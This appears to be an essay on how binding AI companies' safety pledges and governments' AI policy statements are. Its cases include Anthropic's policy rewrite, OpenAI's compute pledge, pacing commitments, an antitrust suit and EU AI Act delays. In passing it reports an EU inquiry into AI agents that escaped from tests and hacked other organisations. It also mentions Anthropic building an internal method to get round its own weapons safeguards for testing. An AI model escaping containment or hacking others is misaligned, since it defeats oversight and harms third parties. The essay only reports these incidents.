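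Several verbs became weaker. Anthropic now "expects" to meet some of its own recommendations, "aspires" to advance others, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept "commit" mainly for procedures, such as protecting employees who report violations. The reporting duties are firmer than they were in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic did not lower any precautions already in place.

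Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's remark to *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, but Anthropic had already considered the danger of a "race to the bottom" in 2023 and drawn the opposite conclusion.

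### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and says the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", the image behind the Odyssean guidance that central banks sometimes give.

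The warning is easy to find in the October 2024 version, in a note about rivals that pass a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. The only comparable passage in the 2023 version is about an extreme emergency, and the warning is harder to find there. Anthropic also told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

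A critic commenting under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, and that this is very different from following it only if competitors did the same. An earlier forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, had argued that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. These criticisms can both be true, because the promise sounded unconditional to many readers but the company could withdraw it by a board vote.

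The pledge was still a weak form of commitment, because withdrawing it damaged Anthropic's reputation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now regard every AI company's safety pledges as worthless.

The new policy does contain goals that outsiders can follow. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so that it could find and fix weaknesses first. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, about three months early. Anthropic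 gave an intention, a date, a test and a rough credence in advance, which is more than OpenAI gave for its research intern. But Anthropic also judged the result, and "moderate" could mean a probability of 0.5 or 0.8.

Another part of the policy depends on what Anthropic expects of itself. Its threshold for automated research applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in papers for its planned sale of shares, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction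 of the company's research. But Anthropic partly chooses how fast its research goes, so its expectation includes a forecast of its own choices.

Later that month Anthropic paused after all. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In February Anthropic had given up a promise to pause but kept the option, and in April it had added a sentence to make that clear. It was therefore a mistake to read the February change as a prediction that Anthropic would never pause alone.

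### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it "may adjust" its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The clause leaves OpenAI the option of lowering its safeguards, but it is neither a prediction that OpenAI will do so nor a statement that it intends to.

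OpenAI attached conditions to the option that are closer to commitments. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Cutting safeguards in secret would clearly break these terms. An outsider would find it much harder to dispute OpenAI's conclusion that an adjustment did not "meaningfully" add to the risk.

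The clause allows OpenAI to skip a precaution that would achieve little because the danger already exists. But small additions to the risk can accumulate. Suppose one company's careless release creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and five other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each could say that its own contribution was not meaningful, although together they would have raised the risk to 12.5%. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the careless company doesn't prevent this, because all five can meet it with safeguards that are only slightly stronger.

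Anthropic's current policy also allows it to argue that its models add little to a danger that others have created. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This rule puts more weight on internal approval, and less on telling the public, than OpenAI's clause does.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the work. OpenAI could choose whether to allocate that computing power, even if the goal of solving the problem proved impossible.

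In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his colleagues had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the fifth it had promised. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety. In August 2024 he wrote that the company remained committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

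He presented this as the promise of the previous July, but it differed in two ways. The original promise was for research on controlling very advanced AI, while the new one could cover any safety work, including product tests. The original promise was also for a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, whereas a fifth of all computing resources would have grown with the company. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled it every year, the promised 20 units would be only 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

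OpenAI had never published a schedule or a way of measuring the share. It could have used little of the promised computing power in the first year and still planned to catch up by July 2027. The researchers who had joined the team because of the promise were best placed to complain, but they could see only the requests that the company refused.

### Slowing down if others do

Two commitments in Anthropic's current policy concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions and delay development until it has done so. Neither commitment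 applies when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation Anthropic considered likely enough to justify rewriting the policy. Anthropic also says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check what a company was doing. Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". The second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, depended on other companies in democratic countries, and the third depended on governments, including authoritarian ones.

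According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman replied the same day, saying that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Soon afterwards, the article reports, he said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that slowing down did not mean stopping. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile.

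Such statements can change what other companies expect. Suppose two firms must each decide whether to slow down. If both do, the result is worth 8 to each of them, and if neither does, it is worth 4. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 6. Let p be the first firm's credence that the second will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 8p to the first firm, and keeping its pace is worth

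6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p.

It should slow down only if p is above 2/3. Say it starts with a credence of 0.5, and thinks that a rival that was going to slow down would announce this with probability 0.9, while one that wasn't would make the same announcement with probability 0.3. When the rival makes the announcement, the credence rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

which is enough. But if insincere rivals would make the announcement with probability 0.6, the credence rises only to 0.6, which is not. An announcement is better evidence if it would be expensive for an insincere company to make. Letting evaluators into the building is more expensive than posting a message.

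Two firms can each sincerely say "we will slow down if you do" and still both keep their pace for years without breaking their word, because each is waiting for the other to slow down first. A firm can break the deadlock by going first if it thinks the other will follow. Suppose it gives its rival a 0.9 chance of slowing down if it visibly slows down itself, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Then slowing down is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and keeping its pace is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2. These forecasts are conditional on the firm's choice, so it can compare the options without a credence about which it will choose, and even a defender of the strong thesis could accept the comparison.

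Going first doesn't work if the rival gains too much by racing ahead. If overtaking a slower competitor is worth 10 instead of 6, the rival will prefer that to the 8 it would get by following. The rival will then have reason to break a promise to follow, so someone else has to enforce it. This may be why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation in November that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. A law can also make everyone start on the same date.

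Amodei reported in the same essay that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so by then it had started to keep the unilateral promise. He also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This conditional intention is much harder to check, because the condition is a change in the company's own beliefs. If Anthropic denied that its beliefs had changed, nobody outside the company could show that they had.

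### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that paying customers will get less for their money as a result. According to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the case relies on Amodei's first essay and on the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the day it appeared.

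Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an agreement, not just parallel conduct. If four chief executives had each read the same safety reports and independently decided to slow down, they would have had a good defence.

The plaintiffs therefore treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, describing the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint contains no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between companies. The plaintiffs present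 this request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman had replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and an OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Under antitrust law, a company's promise to slow down if a named rival does so looks like an offer of a deal, while a vague hope that the industry will slow down gives little reassurance. An agreement can restrain trade even if all the companies involved mean well. The safest statements are promises a company can keep whatever its rivals do, such as Anthropic's promise about evaluators, but Anthropic had just explained why it would no longer promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

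Some critics doubt that the companies need special treatment. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. Those circumstances make Amodei's essay weaker evidence of a willingness to give something up, though they don't show that he was insincere.

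### When a stated intention is a false statement

Judges have long treated a statement of intention as a statement of fact about the speaker's mind. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a company's directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve the company's buildings and expand its business, but they wanted it to pay urgent debts. Lord Justice Bowen held that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", so the directors had misrepresented a fact.

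American law takes a similar view. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of court-made law, a person who declares an intention she does not have makes a fraudulent representation. If she had the intention and later changed her mind, she did not commit fraud, even if someone relied on what she said. If Ruth tells the new school on Tuesday that she intends to come and decides against it on Thursday, her statement was true when she made it. It would have been false if she had already accepted a post elsewhere and only wanted the school to stop interviewing.

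To prove that Anthropic's promise to pause was fraudulent, a critic would have to show that Anthropic did not mean it in 2023. Anthropic's decision to rewrite the promise more than two years later is poor evidence of that. OpenAI began refusing its own team's requests for computing power much sooner after its pledge, so those refusals are somewhat better evidence of what it originally intended. But a company can also sincerely plan to share computing power and then find that every other team wants it.

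A contract can bind a person to a promise made sincerely. American courts may also enforce a promise without a contract if the speaker should have expected people to rely on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, so people evidently do rely on such practices. But an employee who sued over the promise to pause would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a policy whose terms allowed the board to change it.

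In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies extra protection when they make "forward-looking" statements to investors, including statements of "the plans and objectives of management for future operations". Investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over such a statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the speaker had "actual knowledge" that it was false. Because either defence is enough, some courts have held that good warnings protect even a speaker who knew the statement was false. On that reading, the act gives such a speaker more protection than ordinary fraud law does.

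The protection doesn't extend to statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and Anthropic's announcement that it had met its research threshold appeared in the documents for such an offering. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion in those documents is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion.

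California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about their compliance, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

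A developer may therefore change its mind, but until it changes the published framework, it has to follow it. Sincerely deciding that a rule has become pointless is no defence for breaking it. This gives the public, through the attorney general, the claim that it lacked under Anthropic's 2023 policy. It also gives companies a reason to fill their frameworks with goals and expectations, which are easier to comply with than promises. Anthropic says that it handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm.

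The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against companies that never meant to deceive anyone. That law prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and under the FTC's 1983 policy statement a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

In 2004 the FTC alleged that Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had acted unfairly by applying a new privacy policy to information it had already collected. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, and the new policy allowed sharing. The company settled. It was free to adopt a different policy for new customers, but the earlier ones had handed over their information under the old promise. An AI company's safety pledge rarely involves such a clear exchange,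 so a customer who objected to a later change would first have to show what she had given up in return for the pledge.

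## 2021 to 2026: Governments' forecasts of their own AI rules

Companies have to obey a law until someone else changes it, but governments can often change it themselves, so the people who set a date in a statute can also cancel it. The European Union postponed part of its AI Act six days before the rules were due to apply.

### The moving dates of the AI Act

When the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, it wanted to give companies two years to prepare after the law took effect. The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, so most of it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, including the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Companies were waiting for technical standards that would explain how to comply, but these were late.

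In June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards weren't ready. A month later, dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year delay. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," but in November the Commission proposed a delay.

Regnier was right about the law as it stood, but companies wanted to know whether the dates would hold, and anyone who took his words as a forecast was misled. Virkkunen's conditional statement was more useful because companies could tell from it that they should watch the standards. Neither official could have guaranteed the outcome, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, decide whether to adopt what the Commission proposes.

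CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that, under the proposal, the stand-alone rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards or other guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Companies would have had to predict both the progress of the standards and the Commission's decision. The final law instead made the proposal's latest dates the fixed start dates.

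| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for national test schemes, called sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

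The Council approved the change on 29 June 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. Another firm, Garrigues, described the timing as "the very last minute". The new law also added bans, including one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. That ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

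### Whether to prepare for a date that may move

Until late July, companies faced a legal deadline that they could reasonably expect to be postponed. Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), a guide for businesses, advised them in May to keep preparing for 2 August because the delay had not yet been adopted. The guide was right about the law, but companies also had to consider how likely the law was to change.

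Suppose a company that prepares loses 10 if the date moves, because it has to redo work once the standards appear. A company that waits loses 20 if the date holds, through penalties and rushed work. If p is the probability that the date will hold, preparing has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) and waiting has one of 20p. Preparing is better only if p is above 1/3. (These numbers are invented, as are the other probabilities below.)

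The companies' decisions can also affect p, because legislators have a stronger reason to postpone the rules if few companies are ready. Suppose the date has a 0.8 chance of holding if most companies prepare and a 0.2 chance if few do. Companies will prepare if they expect the date to hold and wait if they expect a delay, so whichever they expect will probably happen. Both expectations support themselves, as the robot's beliefs about its motor do in fixed-point decision theory.

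If the Commission wanted companies to prepare, it therefore had a reason to sound certain whatever it privately expected, which makes its assurances weaker evidence. Companies may also take the December 2027 date less seriously now that the EU has moved the earlier one, although those that had waited for the standards were partly right to do so. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee more time. If the standards are ready by December 2027, the main reason for another postponement will be gone.

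The delay was also narrower than some companies may have hoped. An article in the National Law Review warned them not to treat it as a broad pause. The Commission still gained its powers over general-purpose models on the original date. Within months, it was considering whether to use them against two of the largest developers.

### Investigations that might open in December

In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month, and Reuters relayed the report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes that Bloomberg's unnamed sources also thought the decision might be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information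 and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no formal investigation by 6 December.

The sources may have known what officials intended, but "as early as December" is compatible with almost any probability that the investigations would open that month. Even if the Commission had an exact figure, it would have had a good reason not to publish it. A regulator that publishes a 0.8 chance of opening an investigation while it is still reading the companies' replies looks as if it has prejudged the case.

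Lawyers also disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A forecaster would have to estimate separately the chance that the Commission opens an investigation and the chance that it can impose a fine.

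### Britain's promised AI bill

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Less than two weeks after Labour won the election, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, did not include an AI bill. It said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", BusinessCloud reports. This wording is weaker because the government could plausibly claim to have kept such a promise whatever happened.

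In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the legislation would come within the next year. This forecast, the easiest of the government's statements to check, was wrong. By June 2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill for the next session of Parliament. In November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025), the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked when the government would publish a consultation and introduce the bill.

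Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, gave no date when he answered a similar question in January, writing that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). "Speculate" is an odd word for a government to use about its own plans, but this answer at least didn't imply that a bill was coming. The King's Speech in May 2026 didn't mention one, as the privacy association IAPP noted.

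By the autumn Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Narayan was attending cabinet as AI minister. In a letter to a House of Commons committee in September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan then told an audience at the Labour conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

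In a speech on 12 October, which the government published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The government decides what is necessary, so nobody can easily show that it has broken this promise. The promise has the same weakness as Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

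In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government was "considering" how to strengthen a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords. Later that month, the government proposed a new clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The government made this concrete proposal shortly after a noncommittal statement, but more than two years after the manifesto there was still no AI bill.

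In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The government's AI Security Institute can test new models before release only if the developers cooperate. The committee listed a right of access to models and a power to stop their release among the missing powers.

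On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a domestic law to slow the most advanced AI. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying that a law that deprived Britain of access to the best models would be "counterproductive". His objection depends on what a law might do, and it shows more clearly than "wherever necessary" what could change the government's mind. It doesn't rule out narrower rules, such as the proposed powers of inspection.

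### What President Trump's statements predicted

US President Donald Trump's statements on AI in the autumn of 2026 were mixed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

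The "hoax" remark was a judgement about AI, and a risky basis for predicting that the government would do nothing. He announced the task force three weeks later, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under existing consumer protection law. In his remark about guardrails, he indicated that he would accept something, but he did not say what it was or whether he would propose it.

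The statement of 19 November comes closest to a forecast. A listener could reasonably infer that Trump would not propose a strict AI law and might veto one. But he did not define "robust", so he could, for example, accept a reporting requirement and still claim to have been consistent.

His record was probably a better guide. On his first day back in office in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In December 2025 he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Someone relying on these decisions would have expected him to oppose new regulation even after the remark about guardrails, but might not have expected the Federal Trade Commission's investigation.

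### Forecasting for a successor

Biden's order also shows why officials find it hard to forecast their own government's policy. They may lose office before the decision comes. Suppose a minister thinks that her government has a 0.7 chance of surviving until next year. If it survives, it will introduce her bill with probability 0.8, while a new government would do so with probability 0.2. The bill's chance of being introduced is then

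0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

If she forgets the election or rivals in her own party, she will say 0.8. In May 2026 the law firm Freshfields thought the prime minister's fate was the biggest issue for the programme in the King's Speech.

Even after a law passes, legislators can change it. A British Parliament can't stop a later one from repealing its laws, and the EU's legislators were free to postpone their own deadline. Budget offices can assume that current law will continue, but a company deciding whether to hire compliance staff needs to know how likely the law is to change.

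An official forecast can also change a bill's chances. Suppose legislators and lobbyists put more work into bills they expect to pass, so that when a minister announces a probability q that her bill will become law, its actual chance is 0.3 + 0.5q. The only accurate announcement is 0.6. If she announces 0.9, the chance rises to 0.75, so her forecast is too high but the bill is more likely to pass. The effect could go the other way if a confident forecast made her opponents work harder.

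### Whether ministers should give probabilities for their own bills

The best argument for asking ministers for numbers is that their usual wording is of little use to anyone who has to plan. "Under consideration" could mean a probability of 0.05 or 0.6, and the company in the earlier example would prepare at 0.6 but not at 0.05. Ministers also know things that outsiders don't, such as whether lawyers have started drafting. If they published probabilities, people could check over many bills whether those given a 0.7 chance became law about 70% of the time.

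A minister who wants her bill to pass has a reason to exaggerate its chances, and readers who know this will discount her forecast. If she honestly gives a probability of 0.4, her allies may wonder whether she is trying. Vavova's objection to treating one's own choice like a lottery also applies. The minister might also rely too heavily on her current intentions, as Poon and colleagues' participants did.

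Whether a bill becomes law depends on both the government's decision and Parliament's. Suppose a bill can become law only if the government introduces it, and that it would then pass with probability 0.95. If a minister gives the bill a 0.38 chance of becoming law, her implied probability that the government will introduce it is 0.38/0.95 = 0.4. The strong thesis rules out that credence only if the decision to introduce the bill is hers and she is making it now.

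For a decision coming soon, she could publish only the 0.95 and a statement of what the government intends, as a chief executive could. People without a stake in the bill could then estimate the rest. Companies would learn less than they would from an honest overall figure, but she would have less opportunity to influence the result by publishing an inflated one.

Outsiders can make useful estimates only of events with a clear test, such as whether the Commission will open a formal investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI by 31 December 2026. "Will Britain legislate wherever necessary?" has no such test. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The Act's original high-risk date did not hold, so an outsider who had given it a 0.4 chance of holding would have scored 0.16.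 If Regnier's "There is no pause" meant a probability of 0.95, he would have scored about 0.90. But he gave no number, and he may only have been describing the law.
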